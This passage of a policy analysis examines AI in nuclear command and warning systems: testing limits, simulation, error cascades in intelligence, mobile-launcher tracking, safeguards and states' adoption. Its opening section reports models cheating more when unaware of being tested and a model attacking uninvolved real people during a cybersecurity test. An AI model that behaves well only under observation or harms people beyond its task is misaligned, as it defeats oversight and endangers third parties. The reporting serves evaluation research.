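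Other findings suggest that models behave better in tests. In a talk on evaluation awareness, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. The talk's summary, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), concludes that traditional safety tests are now much less informative than they were. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and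 peralice calls it very tentative.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour, but the effect varies in both size and direction, so nobody can yet correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score. Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. The company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

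The rule of three assumes that trials resemble real use, so it doesn't help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Three million successful tests would then show only that the model behaves well in tests. A simple image classifier that receives one photograph at a time does not have this problem, but a language model advising a headquarters might, because its instructions and documents could reveal whether a crisis was an exercise.

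Asking the model beforehand what it would do isn't a reliable alternative. AISI researchers studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

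### Simulation and synthetic data

One reply to these difficulties is that developers can now simulate real use quite well. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in these answers with how often it misbehaved after release. Because the messages came from real users, the new model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in real use.

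The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. For the newest model in the study, though, it did no better overall than assuming no change. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error of that size, a system forecast to give one false attack warning in 20 years could give about one a year.

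Warning centres could similarly replay their archives of sensor data, including known false alarms. A new detector could work through decades of harmless events in days, which would give a much better estimate of its false-alarm rate than a few years of live trials. But the method needs records of earlier use, and no archive contains a nuclear attack. Williams and colleagues also found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real software environments, so old recordings would be a poor guide to a detector's performance with new satellites unless engineers adjusted for the difference.

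Synthetic data can partly make up for the lack of real data. Engineers understand the physics of a rocket's exhaust well enough to simulate thousands of launches in different weather and from different angles. They know much less about which decoys an enemy would use or which sensors it would destroy first. Catching 10,000 simulated attacks shows that a detector can recognise the kinds of attack its designers imagined. Those attacks all depend on the same assumptions, so counting them as 10,000 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. SIPRI raises a similar concern about wargames, in which an AI system might only repeat what is already known.

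Simulation is better for ruling a system out than for proving it safe. If a detector misses even one plausible simulated attack, it has a weakness. But it could detect thousands of simulated attacks and still miss a real one, because a real enemy might do something the simulations didn't include.

### Running AI alongside people and older software

A nuclear force could also run new software in parallel with the existing system, on live data but with no authority. This is probably the best way to measure false alarms under current conditions. In the imaginary warning centre, the software would process 50,000 harmless events in five years. If it produced no false alarms, the rule of three would put its false-alarm rate below 0.006 per cent, or about 0.6 false alarms a year. But each major update to the model would partly restart the count, and commercial developers now release new models every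 few months.

Parallel running can't show whether officers would trust the software too much unless they see its results, but seeing them gives the software some influence, whatever its formal authority. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting wanted tests of people and software working together. The resulting policy options include barriers against "function creep", in which a support tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. Moving a tool to a riskier job would require a new review, new tests and new permission.

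A stronger reply from supporters of AI is that people and older software have never passed these tests either. No warning officer has judged three million alarms, and the existing system produced serious false warnings in 1979 and 1980. A fair test would compare the existing system with and without the AI on the same recorded events. If the AI dismissed nine of every ten false alarms and added none, that would be good evidence of an improvement.

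This comparison makes the standard more reasonable, but it counts only the error of treating a false alarm as real. Software that dismissed every alarm would get a perfect score, because every alarm of a large attack so far has been false. The comparison also omits the risk that copies of the same model could repeat the same error on every shift. The case for adding AI as an extra check, while the older system keeps working independently, is therefore stronger than the case for replacing that system.

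### Who would set the tests

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* is the most detailed American proposal for organising such tests. It builds on the civilian framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and focuses on three risks: false statements a model presents confidently, people's excessive trust in its output, and attacks on its data or software. It would apply stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence, so a model of how warheads age would face less scrutiny than one that supports attack warning.

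Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. The memo also recommends that the AI office and DARPA join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior defence and energy officials that oversees the arsenal, because the council lacks AI specialists.

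This arrangement would bring together people who know the weapons and people who know the software. It would also have Strategic Command help judge tools it wants to use, although the AI office would provide some independence.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo builds on NIST's civilian framework, while its summary of the 2026 meeting warns against assuming that general methods of checking AI will work in nuclear settings, where the standard is likely to be much higher. Participants described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general certificate hard to rely on. The two positions are compatible if NIST's framework supplies the list of risks and nuclear organisations set the tests and pass marks for each use.

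Neither publication proposes those pass marks. For an attack-warning tool, officials would have to decide how many false alarms a year they could accept, how much risk of missing an attack they would take to reduce that number, and what evidence would show that two detectors fail for different reasons.

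## Conventional AI that influences nuclear decisions from outside

Conventional military AI can influence nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear-weapon system. Minimum test scores for nuclear AI would apply only to software that a nuclear force wants to install, so a conventional headquarters can adopt an AI tool that doesn't meet them. The tool's output can still reach a president who is deciding whether to put bombers on alert. Conventional AI can also change an opponent's nuclear plans by threatening the missiles and submarines those plans depend on.

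### Shanahan's argument

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote about the first of these effects in 2025 and again in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026). There he argued that the gravest danger AI poses to nuclear operations may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from machines that can launch weapons.

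His argument starts from the premise that a president considering nuclear use would learn about the opponent from satellites, intelligence reports and staff papers, many of which come from organisations with no nuclear role. This premise is hard to dispute. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan points out that a huge number of ordinary networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could.

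Shanahan then argues that AI will spread through those neighbouring organisations and that its errors will pass from one to the next. The spread is well under way. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon is putting most of its AI effort into planning, intelligence and operations. It is less certain how far the errors will pass. Intelligence agencies passed on mistakes long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the effects might differ little from earlier ones. But he worries that several small errors could compound once many models depend on one another's output.

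The most distinctive premise is that leaders may not know AI shaped the advice they receive. The commander of a warning centre knows what software the centre has bought, but someone reading an intelligence report sees only the finished text. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) counters that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice. That may well be true when they know the advice came from a machine, but a president can't apply that scepticism to a chatbot's conclusion presented as an agency's own.

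If Shanahan is right, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches leaves much of the problem unsolved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began its study of commercial technology with a similar worry. According to NTI (2025), its advisers were concerned that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient when AI can make people's information less reliable.

### One error, from photograph to briefing

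Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a limited conventional war. One side's army uses an image classifier to count vehicles in satellite photographs of the other's bases, including a base for mobile nuclear missiles. The classifier usually finds 12 launchers there. One night the crews cover eight of them with a new kind of netting. The classifier's training photographs included nothing like it, so the next morning it records four launchers.

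An intelligence officer asks a language model to summarise the day's reports on the base. The model combines the count with news of a fuel delivery and writes that eight launchers have left, although the count shows only that they weren't detected. The summary doesn't mention that the count came from software. The officer checks the summary against the database, which does show four launchers where there used to be 12.

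A second agency's software picks up the summary and repeats the claim in its own report. The staff preparing the president's briefing now have two reports that agree, so they write that multiple sources indicate the opponent is dispersing its nuclear missiles. The president puts bombers on alert. The opponent notices and sends its launchers out of the base for protection, and the next photographs seem to confirm the original report.

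The second report does most of the damage. Suppose the staff had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the launchers had left, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that such a report is nine times as likely when launchers have left as when they haven't. If the reports were independent, the odds after *n* of them would be:

odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 9ⁿ

One report would raise the chance to 50 per cent, two independent reports to 90 per cent and three to about 99 per cent. But the second agency copied the first, so the chance should stay at 50 per cent however many agencies repeat the claim. Even 50 per cent is too high, because the factor of nine holds only for photographs like those the army used to test the classifier.

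The officer consulted the database and the staff looked for a second source, so nobody in this story skipped a check. But only someone who opened the photograph would have noticed the netting.

### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a similar incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

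*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises CNN's account of an intelligence error involving AI. An analyst at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about a ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board the ship when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

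The account rests on unnamed sources, one of whom said the error "almost started a war". Ruberry (2026) repeats the phrase in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and somebody to choose to use nuclear weapons. The incident is much better evidence for the early steps of Shanahan's argument, because a chatbot's false statement became an official report that set American forces in motion against another nuclear power.

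The incident is weaker evidence that the report's readers didn't know about the AI. CNN could not even establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the incident to show the limits of relying on a human in the loop, since people were involved throughout. But people also caught the mistake. They were checking a ship's cargo, a physical fact, before an operation that they could still call off. A claim that an opponent is preparing to attack would be much harder to check, and reviewers might have only minutes to do it.

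### Automation bias and epistemic capture

Shanahan names two dangers for people who read such reports, the familiar one of automation bias and "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious. The second term fits his warning that AI may shape what commanders believe to be true. On that reading, epistemic capture happens when a staff gets so much of its information about the world from software that it has nothing independent to check it against.

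An officer who accepts software's count of four launchers without opening the photograph shows automation bias, and opening the photograph would correct it. But if the same software also chose which photographs the officer sees, wrote the other reports on the base and suggested which questions to ask, the officer could check everything carefully and find that it all agreed. Training people to be more suspicious helps in the first case, but in the second the staff need information that didn't come through the software, such as a report from someone who has seen the base.

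More information can make decision-makers more dependent on AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Someone with 500 reports to read has to depend on a summary. Even an accurate model carries some risk, since people tend to check a reliable model less. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, asks how a commander could know whether to act on a model's output about the future. An officer can check a model's count against the photograph it came from, but has no comparable way to check a forecast.

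Presidents have always relied on other people to select the information they see, and a shared assumption can mislead an intelligence agency even without software. KGB officers misled their own leaders by sending the reports those leaders expected. But rival agencies sometimes disagree, so a president can see that the evidence is uncertain. If they all draft their reports with similar AI models, some of that disagreement may disappear, and the evidence will then look stronger than it is.

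### Shared networks and sensors

The American military is also deliberately connecting its conventional and nuclear networks. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services, so that an Air Force sensor could pass a target to an Army missile battery, for example. It depends on AI to sort the data. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the name (CJADC2) to include allies. The public summary of the JADC2 strategy, from March 2022, lists integration with nuclear command and control as one of five lines of effort.

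The risks of integration depend on what the conventional and nuclear systems share. If nuclear commanders only receive a copy of the conventional operational picture, a false launcher count can reach them, but a fault in the conventional network can't interfere with their orders. If the two systems also share communication links, a fault or cyberattack on the conventional side could delay a valid order, but an enemy would have to cut more links to isolate the nuclear forces. The choice therefore affects both parts of the always/never rule, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when validly ordered and never be used otherwise.

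Many sensors already provide warning of both nuclear and conventional attacks. American missile-warning satellites, built to detect a nuclear attack, also detected the conventional missiles that Iran fired at bases in Iraq in January 2020, which gave troops time to take shelter. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* contrasts this with most of the nuclear age, when governments kept nuclear warning systems largely separate from those used for conventional fighting. New software for conventional missile defence could now change what a nuclear warning centre receives, even if the centre never bought that software.

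Analysts call this mixing of conventional and nuclear systems entanglement. The Washington research organisation CNAS (2025) treats it as one of three main kinds of AI-related nuclear risk, alongside AI in NC3 and wider threats to strategic stability. An attack on a shared system can look like preparation for nuclear war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of anti-satellite weapons, which China tested in 2007 and India in 2019. These weapons endanger satellites important to both conventional and nuclear forces, especially where the two share warning systems.

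Conventional targeting software could cause the same misunderstanding on the ground. It might recommend destroying a radar that guides air-defence missiles, when the opponent also uses that radar to watch for nuclear attack. The software would have correctly identified the radar and judged its conventional value, but the strike would remove part of the opponent's nuclear warning, and the opponent might suspect that this was its purpose.

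### When the AI works

Errors are the main danger when AI shapes the information leaders receive, but AI that finds an opponent's nuclear forces can be dangerous because it works. Shanahan calls the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising. A country that no longer trusts its mobile missiles and submarines to survive an attack has more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its own nuclear systems contain no AI.

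AI helps a tracker partly by saving time. If a launcher can move in any direction after a satellite photographs it, the area where it might be is:

area = π × (speed × delay)²

A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 20,000 square kilometres two hours after it was photographed. If software finds the launcher in the photograph and passes on its location within ten minutes, the area to search is only about 140 square kilometres.

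The attacker must then destroy every launcher, or nearly every one. Suppose that a country has 20, that the attacker finds each with a probability of 95 per cent, and that it destroys 95 per cent of those it finds. If the outcomes are independent:

chance of destroying all 20 = (0.95 × 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, about two launchers survive. An attacker who could find only half of the launchers would leave about ten.

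The two governments would probably draw different conclusions from these numbers. A potential attacker with an 87 per cent chance of facing retaliation has good reason not to attack. But the other country once expected ten launchers to survive and now expects two, and missile defences might be able to stop the missiles those two fire. It could respond by dispersing its launchers earlier in a crisis, letting local commanders decide when to fire, or preparing to launch on warning. Any of these would make accidental or unauthorised use more likely, even if the potential attacker never seriously considered attacking.

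Assuming independence may also overstate the defender's chance of keeping at least some launchers hidden. If all 20 crews hide their launchers in the same way and a model learns to recognise it, all the launchers could become detectable at once.

The 2026 bombing of Iran gives governments some reason to worry about conventional attack. According to The New Republic, it killed the supreme leader and much of the Revolutionary Guards' command, and severely damaged missile production. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but officials in nuclear-armed states may still wonder whether similar intelligence could find their own leaders and launchers, although a factory is far easier to find than a missile that moves every few hours.

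### Hiding improves too

Even with better tracking, finding a mobile launcher once isn't enough, because it can move before the weapon arrives. During a 30-minute missile flight, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres, so an attacker who knew its exact location at the moment of firing would still have about 1,260 square kilometres to cover. Roads and terrain would narrow that area, and an attacker with aircraft nearby, or with weapons that accept new coordinates in flight, could narrow it much further.

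A country hiding its launchers can also use AI. It could run an image classifier on photographs of them and adjust the camouflage until the classifier stopped detecting them. Because it knows where its launchers are, it can count every one the classifier misses, while the searching country can't easily learn which launchers it has missed because it doesn't know how many there were. But the hiding country can't be sure that camouflage that fools its own classifier will also fool its opponent's.

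Claims of detection also have a poor record. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying dozens of Iraqi mobile missile launchers. The US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any, and many of the targets were probably decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors and software are far better now, but so are decoys. Governments also keep their best tracking methods secret, so publicly known failures may make mobile launchers seem harder to find than they are.

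Submarines are harder to find than launchers. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses AI that makes the oceans transparent as a possible future capability. The sound of a quiet submarine fades with distance, and although software can extract a faint signal from noise, it can't recover one that never reached the sensor. False alarms are another problem. If a navy divided an ocean into 100,000 squares and its detector wrongly flagged one empty square in 1,000, each search would produce about 100 false contacts. Even if the detector also found every submarine, and there were ten of them, ships and aircraft would have to investigate about ten false contacts for every real one.

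These objections are more reassuring for countries with large forces. If an opponent had an independent 50% chance of tracking each submarine, its chance of tracking all the submarines a country had at sea would be about one in 1,000 for a country with ten, but 50% for a country with one. Small nuclear powers would therefore have reason to worry about tracking long before the United States or Russia did, and an opponent's exaggerated claims about its software could worry them even earlier.

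### Disclosure and maps

A first remedy is to tell leaders when AI has influenced the information they receive. Shanahan wants American leaders to require, at a minimum, explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. In the hypothetical case, a label disclosing the use of AI in the first summary might have prompted someone to look at the photograph.

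But with well over a million people using the Pentagon's AI platform, the label could soon appear on almost everything, and readers would learn to ignore it. An "AI-assisted" label also doesn't show whether the AI corrected a comma or invented a fact. Attaching the disclosure to each important claim, along with the claim's source, would be more useful. The staff would then have seen that both reports about the launchers came from one automated count. This works only if every office in the chain keeps the disclosures, including offices that don't know their work will reach a nuclear planner.

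Shanahan also proposes mapping how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and showing the results to senior leaders. A complete map is probably impossible. Among 250 NC3 systems there are 31,125 possible pairs (250 × 249 ÷ 2), and adding 250 conventional systems raises the total to 124,750. Most pairs have no connection, but analysts would have to find the ones that do, and new software can change those connections at any time. Shanahan accepts that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

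A less ambitious method would be to pick a few decisions, such as whether to put bombers on alert, and trace each important claim in the reports that leaders would see back to its origin. Even this would need investigators with access to secret work and enough knowledge of AI to ask good questions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

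### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. NTI warns that both assumptions may no longer hold.

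The main advantage of independent reviewers is that they can question a tool its users like. Their remit also has to be wide enough to include tools like the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship. The framework in FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* concerns AI in NC3, so it would not obviously have covered that chatbot, but a review of "related systems" could. However, a "periodic" review might happen only every few years and miss many changes of model. Reviewers could partly solve this by specifying which changes, such as a new source of data for the president's briefing, should trigger another review.

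The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are developing a menu of specific policies called "firebreaks", which are barriers meant to stop an AI failure from spreading. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to test the proposals in tabletop exercises, first for the United States and then with experts on other countries' nuclear operations. Testing them for other countries is sensible, because a barrier that suits a country with secure submarines might not suit one that fears a surprise attack.

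The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that the major nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Software can enforce such a rule on an agent that tries to send a command or enter another country's network. It is much less useful when the AI only writes a report, because the escalating action then comes from a person who believes the report. The equivalent barrier for information would be a procedure, such as requiring a person to examine the original evidence before any claim that an opponent's nuclear forces had moved could reach the president. That would have stopped the launcher error, but it would also have delayed every true report.

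None of these measures would reassure a country that fears for its own launchers, because the AI that threatens them belongs to its opponent. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government can't prove that it has stopped using software to look for submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would have governments share information about military systems that use machine learning. That could help two navies explain why an uncrewed vessel came too close to a submarine, but it wouldn't make the submarine harder to find. The Arms Control Association also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to discover any kind of error. The countries most worried about losing their forces would benefit most if their opponents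 did this, but they are also the least willing to do it themselves.

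## What nuclear-armed states have adopted and ruled out

The last premise of the template argument is that nuclear-armed states can and will adopt AI for the tasks it already does elsewhere. To test this premise, we count a system as fielded if officials or informed specialists have described it in use, as planned if officials have proposed it or asked for it, and as inferred if outsiders have reasoned that it is likely. By late 2026, the premise was true of the United States for support work. For most other states and tasks, there was too little public evidence to confirm or refute it.

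### The United States

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) compared official documents, technical journals and press reports from the three countries. The United States had published by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second, so some of the apparent American lead may reflect greater openness.

American nuclear organisations have fielded rule-based software in missile warning and commercial language models in the weapons laboratories, and they are bringing AI into NC3 cyber defence. US Strategic Command also uses AI to interpret data. Its commander said in March 2026, while describing an effort to build an "AI-first" workforce, that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026),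 Daryl Kimball quotes the remark as a sign of growing risk, but it doesn't show whether any of the software supports launch decisions.

According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, maintenance records for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, are scattered over about 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface to all of them. The missile may have to stay in service until it is 66 years old, or even 80. Language models do similar work searching records in ordinary offices, so this is one of the better candidates for adapting commercial AI.

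Saalman's list of American systems is much longer and includes the F-35 fighter, sensor pods for the B-52 bomber and experimental aircraft that AI has piloted. For most of these entries, nuclear use is an inference. Some F-35s can carry a nuclear bomb, but software that analyses data from conventional flights need not play any part in a nuclear mission.

All this is small compared with the Pentagon's work on conventional military AI. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat", though only for the time being.

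### Two accounts of AI in NC3

Shanahan said in 2025 that no nuclear state appeared to intend to put AI directly into NC3. This also seems to conflict with the view of 30 specialists who had met at a Federation of American Scientists workshop that February. They broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC2 and NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing.

Most of the conflict comes from the definition of "AI", as it did with Mishra and Reiner's primer. The workshop's summary explains that the AI in American nuclear forces is rule-based. That software is already installed, so nobody needs to intend to adopt it. The summary says only that American work on machine learning for those forces is likely, and it leaves open whether anyone is considering generative AI.

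Definitions only partly resolve the conflict, because American commanders had already expressed interest in newer AI. Saalman records that in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". His wording was vague, but it did express an intention. Shanahan's statement is therefore more convincing for the formal procedures by which leaders decide on nuclear use than for the equipment around them, where officers have since proposed AI for maintenance and even for routing messages.

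### Russia

Russia publishes little about AI in its nuclear forces. The main documented example of automation is Perimetr, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack has destroyed the leadership. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, it follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

Russia announced in 2014 that armed robots would guard some of its missile bases. Its Poseidon torpedo may also use AI, but the evidence for this comes partly from stated plans and partly from inference. Governments sometimes announce weapons to impress other governments, so Russia's announcements are weaker evidence than purchase records would be. Western controls on advanced chips also make Russia's more ambitious projects harder to carry out.

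Russia has a clear motive for automation, because its leaders have long feared an attack that would kill them or cut them off from their forces. This motive alone is not enough to establish what Russia has built.

### China

The strongest evidence from China is contracts, none of which is for a nuclear system. Saalman reports that in 2020 the armed forces' cyber and space branch ordered an AI platform to detect cyber threats. The branch also bought software for processing text in several languages, and the ground forces bought machine-learning tools for modelling. China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, has published research that uses deep learning, for example to simulate debris clouds. This resembles the American laboratories' use of AI, though published research is weaker evidence of adoption than an installed system.

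China's official plans are general. A November 2025 government white paper describes efforts to improve strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. AI could contribute to all of these, but the passage on nuclear forces doesn't commit China to using it for them.

Claims about AI in Chinese missiles are mostly inferences. Saalman states in her summary that China has integrated precision guidance into the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. She is more cautious in her detailed account, where she explains only that AI pattern recognition would help the missile hit moving ships. She writes that two Chinese bombers "may" include some AI. She found no mention of China's submarine-launched missiles in the Chinese discussions of AI she examined.

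China's chain of command could limit how much conventional military AI affects nuclear orders. In a nuclear campaign, orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that run conventional operations. Warning data may be less separate from conventional systems. According to one report that Saalman cites, joint command posts would analyze information from China's radars and satellites, so software at those posts could influence what nuclear decision-makers learn.

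### The other six

Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and neither has disclosed any machine learning in its nuclear command system. In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

Saalman reports that India uses AI in manufacturing missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, including the Agni and Prithvi, but she found no official Indian account of AI in nuclear command. A government report from July 2022 on dozens of military uses of AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the subject with her.

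Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 but has revealed little about its own nuclear software. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on AI in them, although its conventional forces have used AI extensively to suggest targets in Gaza. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow standing orders, and no public evidence shows that software would launch the strike.

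A state that had installed AI throughout its nuclear forces could publish as little about the subject as a state that had rejected AI entirely. Silence is therefore not evidence for or against the premise that commercial and conventional military AI carries over into nuclear-weapon systems.

### What speeds adoption and what slows it

Modernisation makes AI easier to adopt because it provides the digital data and computers that the software needs. In an October 2024 speech published by STRATCOM, General Cotton said the command was moving old NC3 systems to modern information technology and exploring "all possible technologies" to help. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernisation must include AI to succeed, in ways that preserve human control. Participants in the federation's 2025 workshop were more cautious and saw the early stage of the work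 as a chance to decide where AI would be too risky before engineers settled the designs.

Commanders also fear falling behind. In August 2026 the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He listed uses including sensing, logistics, and command and control. He also wanted to preserve human judgement, but commanders who believe that falling behind could be fatal will find it hard to wait for more tests.

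States can have that fear without reliable knowledge of what a rival has built. Participants in the federation's workshop warned that states may assume the worst about each other, even that a rival's warning sensors can trigger a launch automatically. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI can be dangerous without finding every missile launcher, because it only has to weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. The report predicted that an arms race would push states into deploying unsafe AI.

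Rivalry over AI can also lead states to buy non-AI weapons. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose the submarines that carry American missiles. It suggested exploring lorry-mounted missiles to supplement the submarines.

Old hardware is the most basic obstacle. The federation's workshop found that much of the American NC3 system was not modern enough to run AI in its operations. Participants with government experience added that start-ups often had high valuations but few finished products, and that Congress had not set aside clear funding for them.

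Certification makes the delay longer, because engineers must show that a new component works with the rest of the system and does not weaken the safeguards. If a nuclear programme takes ten years and a commercial developer releases a new model every four months, the developer will have released 30 versions by the time the programme is finished. The force can then install the version it tested, by then long out of date, or repeat much of the testing for a new one. A conventional headquarters that uses a chatbot for summaries can simply switch to the new version.

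Secrecy and caution slow adoption too. Workshop participants described NC3 as an area where people won't take risks. They disagreed about leaders' attitudes to AI. Some thought older leaders would distrust it, while others had found leaders keener on it than their staff.

The workshop also found that the United States had no agreed guidance or measures for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. This gap could keep cautious officials from approving a tool, or let enthusiastic ones adopt it without having to meet any standard. By September 2026 NTI was warning that integration was under way without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it.

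### How quickly armed forces absorb AI

These obstacles support an argument from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that the pace at which AI changes matters less for reducing nuclear risk than the pace at which armed forces can absorb it. The centre observes that armed forces usually gain an advantage from a technology more by fitting it into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it, and that this work is slow. It expects military uses of AI to remain unsettled for years, which would leave time for an agreement to shape them, though diplomats often worry that an agreement would be obsolete within months.

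The slow progress of predictive maintenance in the conventional services fits this argument well. The opposing view is that recent AI is spreading much faster than earlier technology. In his September 2026 remarks, Shanahan called the pace of change "relentless" and said developments over the previous year had made the risks worse. The Pentagon's rapid adoption of language models, first for paperwork and then in the war with Iran, supports this view.

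The two sides are partly measuring different things. Officers can start using a chatbot the day it becomes available, without any change in doctrine, but their organisation may take years to learn when to trust it, rewrite procedures and train people to catch its mistakes. Until then, many people are using a tool their organisation hasn't absorbed. The argument for slow absorption is strong for equipment inside NC3 but much weaker for the intelligence and staff work that feeds into nuclear decisions, where rapid use without absorption may be the greater danger.

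### What the suppliers allow

Commercial firms could also slow adoption by refusing to sell AI for certain uses, but most have relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Meta's licence for its Llama models excludes military and nuclear applications, but later that year the company made an exception for American national security agencies. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

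AI companies commonly forbid customers from using their models to develop nuclear weapons. These rules are meant to stop terrorists and states without nuclear weapons from building them, and they haven't kept the models out of the American weapons programme. OpenAI supplies its models to the laboratories that maintain the American warheads, and has said its work there includes efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials.

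The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a supplier can restrict military use of its AI. Anthropic was willing to support most military work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but not mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that attack without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its AI to direct autonomous weapons.

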